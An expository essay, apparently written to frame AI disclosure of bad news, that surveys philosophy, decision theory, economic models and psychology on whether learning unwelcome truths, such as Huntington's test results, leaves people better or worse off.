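# Does Learning the Truth Make People Better or Worse Off? The Evidence, and What It Means for AI Systems That Could Volunteer Bad News

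## What it would mean for the truth to leave someone better or worse off

Philosophers have long asked whether learning the truth benefits people, and psychologists, physicians and economists now study the question by experiment. They often mean different things by "better off" and often answer different questions. The issue arises when a doctor has a test result, an employer knows what everyone earns, or an AI system has unwelcome information that its user hasn't asked for. Genetic testing for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a good case for distinguishing these meanings and questions.

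A child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the altered gene. Anyone who has it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn*. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50 and worsen over 10 to 25 years until death. Researchers isolated the gene in 1993, and a test that predicts the disease in healthy people soon followed. Some drugs ease the symptoms, but no approved treatment slows the disease, so a carrier who learns the result can't yet take anything to delay it. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a gene therapy that might slow the disease, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

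*Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve British adults who lived with this risk and had not taken the test. One of them, called Lisa in the paper, was 33 and married, with one child. Her mother and grandfather had the disease, and she had known of her own risk for 13 years. In bed she would rub her feet together and then try to hold them still, to find out whether the movement was involuntary. Would Lisa be better off if she took the test?

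The answer depends partly on what we compare. Lisa already knows that her chance of carrying the gene is one in two. The test would move that chance close to zero or to certainty, so half the people in her position who take it get good news. If she carries the gene, it will harm her whether or not she learns of it. A fair comparison is therefore between her life knowing the result and her life knowing only that the odds are even, leaving out the harm that the disease would do in both.

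### Three measures of being better off

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families, and whether Lisa's test leaves her better or worse off could depend on which family we use.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. To judge the test, a hedonist would compare how Lisa feels with the result to how she would have felt without it, counting how strong each feeling is and how long it lasts. The period compared matters a good deal, because a bad result might bring a dreadful year and then a decade calmer than the one she would have spent checking her feet. Most psychological studies use something close to this measure, asking people about their mood, anxiety or contentment with life.

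On a desire theory, people do well to the extent that they get what they want. Lisa may want things beyond a certain state of mind, such as to spare any further children the gene or to stop work while she is healthy. She might also want to know, or not to know, for its own sake. Economists adopted this view largely because pleasure is hard to measure, while people's choices seem to reveal their preferences.

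Objective list theorists think that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desire, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people. If knowledge is on the list, Lisa gains something by learning her result even if she hates knowing it and never wanted to know. Critics find this view elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, in which knowledge benefits only people who enjoy it or want it.

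The best-known argument that well-being depends on more than feelings is a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were unreal. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, made the same point by rejecting the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying were true, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune so long as he never found out. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal hurts because betrayal is already bad for the person betrayed.

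Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure out of life when they care about real friends and real achievements for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine is itself a habit that leads to more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone. And even if the betrayal in Nagel's example harms the man before he learns of it, it doesn't follow that learning of it makes him better off.

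In *Harmful Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Guy Fletcher defends that further step, arguing that failing to understand a seriously bad event in one's own life, or in a loved one's, is bad for a person in itself. One of his examples is a patient whose kidney transplant fails. The patient attributes this to the ordinary failure rate, but a relative discovers that the surgeon was drunk. If the relative tells him, he will probably feel worse, perhaps for years. But if he wanted to know why the operation failed, he will have what he wanted. He will also no longer misunderstand something important that happened to him, which Fletcher counts as a separate benefit. So one disclosure can lower the first of these measures while raising the other two.

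Fletcher argues that anguish can't explain all the harm, because this patient thinks he knows what happened and so feels none. He also argues that a thwarted wish to know can't explain all of it. If it did, the relative could help the patient just as much by getting him to stop wanting the truth as by telling him. A person might also long to know what happened to Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, but nobody would pity her merely for not finding out. These arguments rest on judgements about whom we would pity, and a committed hedonist can reject them. Fletcher accepts that the harm of finding out may outweigh the reasons to tell. His claim covers only bad events, and Lisa is a borderline case, because whether she inherited the gene was settled before she was born, but no disease has begun.

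The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Lisa has firmly decided that she does not want to know whether she carries the gene, and a relative lets slip something that proves she does not. She may be overjoyed, even though her wish not to know has been thwarted.

### Three questions and the studies that answer them

Even with the measure settled, it is easy to mix up different questions about truth and well-being. *The calculus of ignorance* (Hills, 2022), a review of a book on why people choose not to know, does this in one sentence. It uses "even though" to contrast the small share of at-risk people who take the Huntington's test with the happiness of those who get a result. Readers will naturally infer that people who decline the test are misjudging their own interests, but that follows only if they would have fared the same as those who took it.

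This topic involves three questions. Do people with accurate beliefs fare better than people with inaccurate ones? Does telling people a truth change how they fare? Do people want to be told? The answer to any one of these can be yes even if the answers to the other two are no.

To study whether accurate beliefs make people better off, researchers usually measure how accurate people's beliefs are and how well the same people are doing, then check whether the two are correlated. For example, they could ask people at risk of Huntington's to estimate their own chance of carrying the gene, and check whether those who answer "about half" are happier than those who guess much lower or higher. But a correlation alone wouldn't show whether people's guesses affected their happiness. A low guess might keep someone cheerful, or a cheerful temperament might lead to a low guess. Nursing a sick parent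 might also make someone both gloomier and better informed.

Self-selection also complicates comparisons between people who have learned a truth and people who have not. Those who learned it often chose to, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect how they fare. *Quality of Life in Prodromal HD*, a study of people who had taken the Huntington's test, warns that they may be more resilient than others at risk, most of whom decline the test.

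Suppose we could score each person's well-being from 0 to 100, both with and without the test result.

| | Without the result | With the result |
|---|---|---|
| People who take the test | 70 | 72 |
| People who decline it | 60 | 50 |

Nobody lives both with and without the result, so a researcher who simply compares the two groups sees only the 72 and the 60, a difference of 12 points in favour of knowing. Only 2 of those points come from the result (72 − 70). The other 10 arise because people who take the test would score higher than those who decline even if neither group learned their result (70 − 60). The researcher also can't tell from this comparison that the people who decline would lose 10 points by learning theirs.

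A disclosure trial deals with part of this. It randomly assigns who receives a piece of true information, so the told and the untold should be alike on average in everything else, and a later difference between them is an effect of the telling. The first REVEAL trial, the model for this design, enrolled parents, siblings and children of people with Alzheimer's disease. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, describes how it worked. Every participant was tested for APOE, a gene of which one variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. The disclosure group received their gene result and an estimate of their lifetime risk that took it into account. The others received an estimate based only on family history, sex and age. Both groups therefore learned about their risk, and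 the trial measured the added effect of the gene result.

Some randomised studies of disclosure have no untold group. In the second REVEAL trial, everyone learned their result, and people were randomly assigned only to a longer or a shorter procedure. Such a trial can provide evidence about how to break news, but it cannot measure the effect of the news itself.

A disclosure trial can fill only the top row of the table, because a trial of grave medical news can enrol only people who agree that they may hear it. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, a 2026 trial that compared telephone with video for giving APOE results, 598 of the 604 people assigned to a group chose to learn theirs. They averaged 16.5 years of education, and four in five had a family history of Alzheimer's. Researchers also tend to exclude the people they most fear harming. The second and third REVEAL trials, according to *Associations between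 self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*, excluded anyone who scored above 25 on a standard anxiety questionnaire or above 26 on a standard depression scale. That precaution is reasonable, but it means that the results provide little evidence about anxious or depressed people. Parens and Appelbaum, quoted in The Hastings Center's *Does Genetic Testing Pose Psychosocial Risks?* (2019), warn against expecting everyone to respond as the people who chose genetic testing did. The trials are least informative about volunteering information that people have not asked for, since many of those people would never have joined a trial.

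Counting who accepts an offer of information is an imperfect measure of whether people want to be told, even though this looks like the easiest of the three questions to answer. People may refuse because the information is difficult to get, not because they want to stay ignorant. Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias Complex*, described the Huntington's test of the time, which required many of a person's relatives to give blood and undergo neurological examinations. Some people at risk said this put them off. Acceptance can also mislead, because some patients seek the test after family or friends have been asking questions, according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, a study of clinics for people at risk of the disease. Anyone who chooses also has to guess how the news will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting, and people are often bad at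 it.

For a desire theorist, a person's choice still comes close to settling what is good for her. One standard objection is the case of a monk, raised in a monastery from early childhood, who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. Lisa might be refusing her result for a similar reason, since she has no experience of living with one. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. This test fails for Lisa, because if she were fully informed she would already know her result and have nothing left to decide. The nearest workable test is what she would want if she knew everything except her result, including how people like her had fared after learning theirs.

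### How a truth can act on a person

A disclosure trial measures the net effect of learning a truth, so an average near zero may hide large effects that cancel out. Most of these effects come about in one of five ways.

- **Decisions:** Lisa could use her result in deciding about children, work or savings, and information has instrumental value when it lets a person decide better.
- **Feelings:** what she believes about her future brings hope or dread now, an anticipatory feeling that she would have even if there were nothing to decide.
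- **The body:** expecting to fall ill can itself bring on symptoms with no physical cause behind them, which doctors call the nocebo effect.
- **Comparison:** a fact about oneself can hurt or console depending on how others are doing, as when Lucy, another of the people whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed, read about younger people already suffering from the disease and felt better about her own position.
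- **Relationships:** Lisa's result would also bear on her child's risk, and she would have to decide whether to tell her family or keep it from them.

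## Why information should never hurt an ideal decision-maker, and when it does

If a truth could affect people only through their decisions, nobody would have a reason to turn it down when it was free. The British statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed about a racehorse called Eclipse. Suppose a gambler knows that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, along with much else about the race. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only the fact about the jockey, and another given everything she knows. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, since each only states how strongly some evidence supports a win. Ayer asked why she should then bet on the figure that uses more evidence.

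Good's answer was that she can expect to do better that way. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s but never published it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

### Good's theorem

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having some condition, and we can score how things will go for her in each case.

| | Healthy (90%) | Sick (10%) | Expected utility |
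|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Treatment | 90 | 80 | 89 |

Expected utility is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Without a test, she should forgo treatment, which gives her an expected utility of 90. A perfect test would let her take the treatment only if she is sick, raising her expected utility to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, so the test is worth 8. If no treatment exists, the test can't change her score, so she still expects 90 and the test is worth nothing.

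Good's theorem is that free information never has negative value for someone who updates her beliefs correctly and cares only about outcomes. The proof has four steps.

1. Someone who chooses without looking picks a single act, which has to serve whatever the information would have been.
2. Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each possible result.
3. For any given result, the best act is at least as good as the one she would have picked without looking, because that act is still available to her.
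4. Looking is therefore at least as good for every result, so it is at least as good on average.

In symbols, write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A after result E. Then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The only difference is that the left side takes the maximum before averaging and the right side takes it after. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income will do at least as well by letting each US state have the tax regime that suits it best as by having one regime for the whole country.

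The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the test result. In the example, treatment is the better choice once the risk passes one in nine, about 11.1%. A test that could only move the patient's risk to 8% or 11% would never change her choice, so it would be worth nothing.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem is about what someone can expect before she sees the information. Ahmed and Salow point out that the information can still leave her worse off, because it can mislead. If the patient's test sometimes gives false alarms, she might take the treatment while healthy and score 90 instead of 100. They also stress that information is "free" only if she gives up nothing she values to get it, including time and other opportunities. One could add that distressing information isn't free either. That would protect the theorem from most of the exceptions below, but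 we could no longer use it to decide whether an upsetting test is worth taking.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists other assumptions. Looking must not change what matters, as it does in a film where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The person must also be certain that she will respond sensibly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Someone who expected to behave like that would have good reason not to look.

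Philosophers have found stranger exceptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. You may buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd" and you buy the losing bet. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look and to buy neither bet. One objection is that anyone who knew the set-up could work out that the hand must be at the middle position. Ahmed and Salow reply that you can't tell from a glance exactly which three positions it has left open. Their reply is debatable, but they need only show that the theorem depends on an assumption that isn't obvious.

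The theorem also depends on a theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Suppose you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding $1,000. A good judge of character has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box. Skyrms argues that the theorist would refuse a free peek inside it, because after peeking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false".

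For most medical or personal news, these puzzles matter much less than the simpler fact that people have feelings about what they believe.

### Adding dread

Economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed in 2001 that a person's utility should depend on her beliefs about the future as well as on what eventually happens. Suppose dread adds −20p² to our patient's score, where p is the risk she believes she faces. Without the test, she believes her risk is 0.1, so dread adds −20 × 0.01 = −0.2. With the test, she has a 90% chance of no dread and a 10% chance of −20, for an average of −2. The test therefore lowers her expected score by 1.8 through dread alone. If the condition is treatable, the test still raises her expected score by 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. If it isn't, the test only adds dread, and she would be better off without it.

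The test doesn't make her more pessimistic on average, since she will believe 0% nine times in ten and 100% one time in ten, which averages to the 10% she started with. If her dread rose in proportion to the risk, as in f(p) = −20p, she would feel −2 on average with or without the test. But under −20p², each further rise in risk hurts more than the last, so certainty of being sick is 100 times as bad as a 10% risk. Mathematicians call this shape concave, and spreading beliefs out around the same average lowers the average of any concave function.

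Another patient's dread might curve the other way. Suppose even a small risk makes her feel awful, so that f(p) = −20√p. At a 10% risk she feels about −6.3, and the test raises her expected feeling to −2. The test would be worth about 4.3 to her even with no treatment available.

Lisa has even odds of carrying the Huntington's gene. She would lose 5 points from a test under the first curve and gain about 4 under the second. If she would feel no dread after good news, the test helps her if living with even odds is more than half as bad as living with a bad result, and hurts her if it is less than half as bad.

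Curvature also explains why information helps with decisions. If we plot the patient's best expected score against her risk, the line falls steeply until the risk reaches one in nine, then flattens because treatment becomes the better choice. This shape is convex, so a test that spreads out her beliefs raises her average score. The test's overall value therefore depends on two curves, one for choices and one for feelings, whose effects can oppose each other.

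*Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) models how patients with concave feelings behave. In this model, the feeling depends on how healthy the patient expects to be after treatment, so a condition that doctors can cure completely causes no dread, and the patient always wants the diagnosis. Our formula counts dread of the condition itself, so even a fully curable condition can cause dread.

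Kőszegi also found that anxiety should keep people away from the doctor only when the news might be very bad. Under f(p) = −20p², a test that moves a 10% risk to 9% or 11% adds 0.002 in dread, while one that moves it to 0% or 20% adds 0.2, so ten times the movement brings a hundred times the dread. In his model, as the news gets smaller, the benefit of choosing a better treatment shrinks more slowly than the dread does, so the benefit outweighs the dread when the news is small. An ordinary cost-benefit account, by contrast, would predict that people are keenest to see a doctor when the problem is serious.

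### Beliefs that people hold partly for comfort

So far the patient's beliefs have followed the evidence. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) instead suppose that people hold whichever beliefs make them happiest on average over their lives. Optimism makes them happier now, because they enjoy looking forward to good things, but it also leads them to make worse decisions.

A little optimism usually makes people better off. Suppose that overestimating your chance of success by e gains you 10e in pleasant anticipation and loses you 50e² through bad choices. An error of 0.01 gains 0.1 and loses only 0.005, because a small move away from the best choice does very little harm. The net gain is largest at an error of 0.1, which gains 1 and loses 0.5. At 0.2 the gain and the loss are equal, and any larger error leaves you worse off than an accurate estimate would.

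In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, investors trade an asset that has a 75% chance of paying off. At the equilibrium price, 78% of them believe the chance is 82% and the rest believe it is 38%. The optimists buy and the pessimists bet against them, and both groups are equally well off by the model's measure. An investor who learned the real odds would have lower average well-being.

People in this model don't know that their beliefs are biased. They can misjudge the odds, but they can't believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. A conclusive test result would therefore leave them no room for optimism. The model coherently explains how the truth could hurt someone, but it assumes that people's illusions are exactly as large as is good for them. Real optimists might have illusions so large that they do more harm than good.

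### Ignorance as self-discipline

Information can also harm people by weakening their willpower. Suppose a man avoids alcohol because he thinks it may do him serious harm, then learns that the harm would be moderate. He would still be better off not drinking, but the harm is no longer large enough to stop him tonight. A person with steady preferences would not have this problem, but this man gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, which economists call present bias.

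Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, modelled people like this, who can find out without expense or effort how much a pleasure will hurt them later. Some of them choose to stop learning before they know the full answer. Carrillo and Mariotti showed that whenever stopping early is an equilibrium, it leaves every one of the person's successive selves better off than complete learning would.

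Some people seem to use ignorance as an excuse for indulgence rather than as a form of self-control. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more.

The same bias can make self-confidence useful. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, consider someone deciding whether to attempt a project without knowing how good she is at it. Suppose the effort counts as a loss of 30 and success as a later gain of 100. Planning ahead, she would want to try if her chance of success were above 30%. But when the moment comes, she values future benefits at only 60% of their full value, so success feels worth 60 and she tries only if her chance is above 50%. The table shows what accurate feedback about her ability would be worth to her earlier self if her chance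 of success were equally likely to be either of two values.

| Her chance of success is | Without feedback | With feedback | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 80% | She tries and expects 30 | She tries only at 80% and expects 25 | −5 |
| 20% or 90% | She tries and expects 25 | She tries only at 90% and expects 30 | +5 |
| 10% or 80% | She doesn't try and gets 0 | She tries only at 80% and expects 25 | +25 |

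In the top row, feedback hurts her because a 40% chance makes the project worth doing but not worth doing *now*. In the middle row, it helps by saving her from overconfidence. In the bottom row, she starts out too discouraged to try, so feedback can't make her worse off. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if someone prefers not to know in order to protect her confidence, anyone with higher initial confidence would also prefer not to know.

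Bad news often arrives anyway, and people may then try to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people know they do this. Someone who always forgets criticism can't fully trust her memories of praise, because she would remember only praise even if she had received plenty of both. Positive thinking can therefore make good news less convincing and leave her worse off overall. Confidence can also make people lazy. A student who only needs to pass might work less after hearing that she is talented.

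### When other people know that you know

Good's decision-maker acts alone, but information can hurt people who plan to share a risk. Suppose one of ten neighbours will need a £10,000 repair, nobody knows which one, and they plan to pay £1,000 each into a fund. If a free survey shows which house needs the repair before they sign, nine of them have no reason to contribute, and the tenth must pay the full £10,000. Before the survey, any neighbour who prefers a certain loss of £1,000 to a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 would therefore prefer that nobody did it.

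Even a private result can hurt the person who has it. If one neighbour is known to have surveyed her own house and is still eager to join, the others will suspect that hers is the one. She would be better off if she could prove that she had never looked. In *Strategic ignorance and information design*, Taneva and Wiseman study what happens when people can publicly commit to not looking at information meant for them. They find that if a planner decides what everyone will learn but overlooks that people may refuse to look, the outcomes can be very different from those intended, even when the planner only wants to help them.

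Knowledge can also change what other people tell you. An adviser whose interests differ from yours already has some reason to be vague. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that the adviser may tell you less when you have some information of your own.

### What should a concerned expert say?

The hardest case is when the person with the information is on your side. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs affect how she feels. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, lay out the model. A patient is about to have an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. Her doctor knows which, wants only what is best for her, and can prove what he says. The patient can't act on the information, so it affects only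 how she feels while she waits.

Let p be the probability the patient assigns to the operation being low-risk. If she prefers not to know, her feeling is ap − b(p − ½)², where *a* measures how much she enjoys good prospects and *b* how much she dislikes having the uncertainty settled early. If she prefers to know, the minus sign before *b* becomes a plus. Her utility from the operation itself is added to this, and nothing the doctor says can change it.

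If a = 10 and b = 8, a patient who would rather not know feels 5 in ignorance. Good news would raise this to 8, and bad news would lower it to −2. She would average 3 if the doctor always told her, so she is right to prefer silence. For a patient who wants to know, always being told would raise the average from 5 to 7. The ideal policy is to tell only the patients who want to be told.

The doctor can't keep to that policy, because he is kind. When he sees that the operation is low-risk, he can cheer up even the patient who prefers ignorance, so he tells her. But she knows he would, so if he says nothing, she concludes the news is bad. In equilibrium, the doctor therefore tells every patient the truth, and the patient who wanted ignorance ends up with an average of 3 instead of 5.

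He could avoid this by promising in advance to say nothing whatever the result, but he would have to keep the promise even if the news was good. The problem also disappears for a patient with a small enough *a*. If *a* = 2, even good news would make her feel worse, so the doctor could stay silent without revealing anything.

The problem gets worse when the doctor can't prove what he says and the patient must choose a treatment. Barigozzi and Levaggi describe a later model of Kőszegi's in which a caring doctor tends to recommend the treatment that suits a good diagnosis, because that recommendation is reassuring. Patients know he does this, so they fear getting the wrong treatment as well as bad news, and the doctor's concern for their feelings makes them more anxious.

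Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) suggest a way to reduce the conflict. They show that when someone dislikes information but can use it, an adviser does best to only recommend an action. A doctor might say "take this drug" without saying how likely the patient is to need it. This spares the patient the most information when the same advice suits many diagnoses. In our original example, only a sick patient should take the treatment, so the recommendation would reveal the whole result.

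*Inform and persuade (2026)* considers a well-meaning expert advising someone who overlooks part of a problem or misreads evidence. Better information can make such a person worse off, but full disclosure is still the expert's best policy.

### Which assumptions can researchers test?

A disclosure trial can isolate the effect on feelings if the information has no practical use. Researchers can also check how steeply anxiety rises with believed risk among untested people, though that would only be a correlation. The relationship might also change over time, with a patient's dread being concave in her believed risk in the week after a result and linear a year later, once she has got used to the result.

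The claim that news leaves beliefs unchanged on average is easier to check. If 10% of a group have a condition, their average estimate of their own risk should be about 10% before they take the test. Suppose they all say 2%. Testing will then make them feel worse on average, even if their dread rises in proportion to the risk they perceive. With f(p) = −20p, they feel −0.4 beforehand and −2 on average afterwards. Because their dread is linear, the whole loss comes from their having been too hopeful.

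Several of the models also predict behaviour. If Brunnermeier and Parker are right, people should be less optimistic when mistakes would harm them more, and they note that weather forecasters and professional oddsmakers are very accurate. Kőszegi's model implies that anxious patients will avoid tests for serious diseases but not for minor ones, and that under certain conditions they will go to the best doctor or to none. He cites a study in which women with worsening symptoms of breast cancer waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or fading, but he doesn't claim that it confirms his model.

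Caplin and Leahy show, however, that an expert can't work out how much to disclose from people's choices, the evidence economists usually rely on. A possible reason is that, in the formulas, patients act on totals. Suppose one patient gets 10 from looking forward to a low-risk operation and 90 from having it, while another gets 2 and 98. With the same *b*, they would make identical choices about whether to take a test, because both totals are 100. Yet a doctor with good news should tell the first patient but not the second. To find out which patient he has, he would need to know how she feels while she waits.

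## Whether people with flattering beliefs about themselves fare better

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a little optimism makes people better off. Psychologists have argued over whether real people's illusions also benefit them since Taylor and Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) challenged the near-orthodox view that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. When the psychologist Marie Jahoda reviewed theories of mental health in 1958, she found that most of them held that mental health requires contact with reality.

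### Three illusions and how they might help

Taylor and Brown argued that most people have too high an opinion of themselves. People think flattering adjectives fit them better than they fit the average person, and that they drive better than others. Students working on a group task rated themselves higher on qualities such as warmth and friendliness than observers rated them. People also overestimate their control. For example, they act as though they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves. They are also too optimistic, and think they are more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident.

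To find out whether these illusions do any good, Taylor and Brown used three of the usual criteria of mental health: being happy, caring about other people and doing productive work. They left out accuracy because including it would have made illusions unhealthy by definition.

Taylor and Brown's most direct evidence concerned mood. In one experiment, researchers arranged for people to succeed or fail at a task and steered how they explained the result. People felt better after a success if they credited themselves rather than the task, and less bad after a failure if they blamed the task rather than themselves. Other experiments had found that a good mood makes people more helpful and sociable. Illusions may also increase effort. Someone who overrates her chances tries harder and gives up later, so she may succeed more often than a realist would, much as in Bénabou and Tirole's account of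 self-confidence. Taylor and Brown thought that illusions might help most when life goes badly. In a study of breast cancer patients, many women believed that they could personally stop the cancer from coming back, even when it was likely to return, and those who believed this tended to adjust better to the illness.

People with flattering beliefs about themselves should run into contrary evidence, so Taylor and Brown also had to explain how the beliefs survive. Other people seldom criticise us to our faces, and when they do, they soften their criticism. We read ambiguous feedback as praise and remember our successes better than our failures. When criticism does get through, its effect may fade, which Taylor and Brown call cognitive drift. A student who fails a test may doubt her abilities for a while and then return to her old opinion. People may deal with recurring criticism by admitting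 to a "pocket of incompetence". A man might say that he is hopeless at tennis, avoid playing, and still think well of himself in general. Taylor and Brown knew of no research on these pockets.

Taylor and Brown also acknowledged that most of their evidence was correlational and that illusions could backfire, for example by drawing people into careers that don't suit them or making them ignore health risks. They suggested that other forces might cancel out these dangers. A man who can't see that he is bad at his job may still come to dislike it and leave. But he may then take another job of the same kind. Taylor and Brown also argued that mildly depressed people lack these illusions, a claim with a large literature of its own.

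### The objection that self-enhancers put people off

Self-enhancement is the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself, and psychologists treat it as a matter of degree. Critics expected it to do harm. Self-enhancers might set goals they can't reach or see no need to improve. They might boast, drive other people away and end up lonely.

Colvin et al. (1995), in *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality*, reported three studies, two of which followed people over time. The researchers compared how people described their own personalities with how trained examiners or friends described them. Some people described themselves more favorably than the examiners or friends did, and independent coders judged these people to be poorly adjusted.

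In *Portrait of the Self-Enhancer* (2003), Taylor, Lerner and colleagues replied by using both sides' methods on the same 92 people, nearly all of them students. The participants compared themselves with their peers on 21 good qualities and 21 bad ones. They also filled in two other measures of self-enhancement and a long set of questionnaires about their mental health. Two judges watched recordings of interviews in which the participants talked about their families, work and stress, and rated how mentally healthy each seemed. A clinician rated the participants' written accounts of their earliest memories.

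Self-enhancers were rated as mentally healthier, but how much healthier depended on who did the rating. Self-enhancement had a correlation of .68 with participants' own reports of their mental health, .23 with the interview judges' ratings and .10 with the clinician's ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The .10 could easily have been chance, and the clinician had complained that he had too little to go on. The interview result is evidence against Colvin et al., though a person with a high opinion of himself may do well in an interview about himself whether or not he is thriving.

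### How researchers measure an illusion, and what goes wrong

The gap between .68 and .23 points to a common problem. When people rate both their qualities and their happiness, some mark everything favourably and others mark everything harshly. Suppose illusions and happiness are unrelated, but this habit accounts for 20% of the variation in each set of ratings. The two sets will then correlate at .20, and a researcher might conclude that illusions make people happy.

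Many studies also lack a benchmark for checking people's self-ratings. If most people say they are more intelligent than average, many must be wrong, but some are right. A researcher who treats every high self-rating as an illusion may be measuring the benefits of real intelligence. Questionnaires that look for implausible claims, such as "I always know why I do things", have a milder version of this problem, because some people who claim unusual virtues do have them.

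One solution is to ask a friend to rate the same quality, then adjust the participant's self-rating for the friend's rating. But the friend may also be wrong, and adjusting for a poor benchmark changes the self-rating little. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the adjusted self-ratings correlated at .94 with the original ones, so they still mostly reflected the participants' own opinions. This implies that participants' and friends' ratings correlated at only about .34 (√(1 − 0.94²)).

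The choice of adjustment matters even more. The simplest is to subtract the friend's rating from the participant's, giving what researchers call a difference score. This goes wrong if the friend also rates how well adjusted the participant is. Let S be the self-rating, F the friend's rating of the same quality, and A the friend's rating of adjustment. Then

cov(S − F, A) = cov(S, A) − cov(F, A),

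where the covariance, cov, is positive when two things tend to rise together. Friends who like someone tend to rate everything about her highly, so cov(F, A) is positive, and subtracting it pushes the result down.

For example, suppose that a self-rating (S) and a friend's rating (F) correlate at .3, that F and adjustment (A) correlate at .4, and that S and A correlate at .12. Since .12 is .3 × .4, the self-rating doesn't help predict adjustment once we know the friend's rating. A researcher who correlates A with the part of S that F doesn't predict will correctly get 0. But subtracting F from S and correlating the difference with A gives (.12 − .40)/√1.4, or about −.24, which may lead the researcher to conclude that illusions are harmful.

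Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, found this pattern in published work when they pooled results from 299 samples (126,916 people) in a meta-analysis. The average correlation was −.17 in the three studies that correlated a difference score with other people's ratings of personal adjustment, and +.12 in studies that avoided this method. Part of the old dispute therefore came from how researchers did the calculation.

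### How large the association is

Dufner and colleagues use "personal adjustment" to mean satisfaction with life, frequent good moods, few bad ones, and few symptoms of depression. The table gives their main results.

| Outcome and type of study | Correlation with self-enhancement | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported adjustment, all studies | .18 | 237 | 117,141 |
| Self-reported adjustment, only studies with an outside benchmark | .20 | 25 | 5,589 |
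| Adjustment as rated by others | .12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for earlier adjustment | .14 | 10 | 1,432 |

These effects are small. A correlation of .18 means that differences in self-enhancement account for about 3% (.18 squared) of the differences in how well adjusted people say they are. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more self-enhancing half of people would be above the median for adjustment, compared with 44% of the less self-enhancing half. When other people rate adjustment, the split would be 54% to 46%.

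The second row is evidence that real ability doesn't explain the association, since the correlation is no lower when researchers check self-views against tests or other people's opinions. The association was about as strong in East Asian samples as in American ones. It was no stronger among people facing illness, unemployment or trauma (.16), which counts against Taylor and Brown's suggestion that illusions help most in adversity. Dufner and colleagues ran four checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and found no sign of it. However, they left out clinical samples, and most participants were young and well educated, so the figures may not apply to people already in difficulty.

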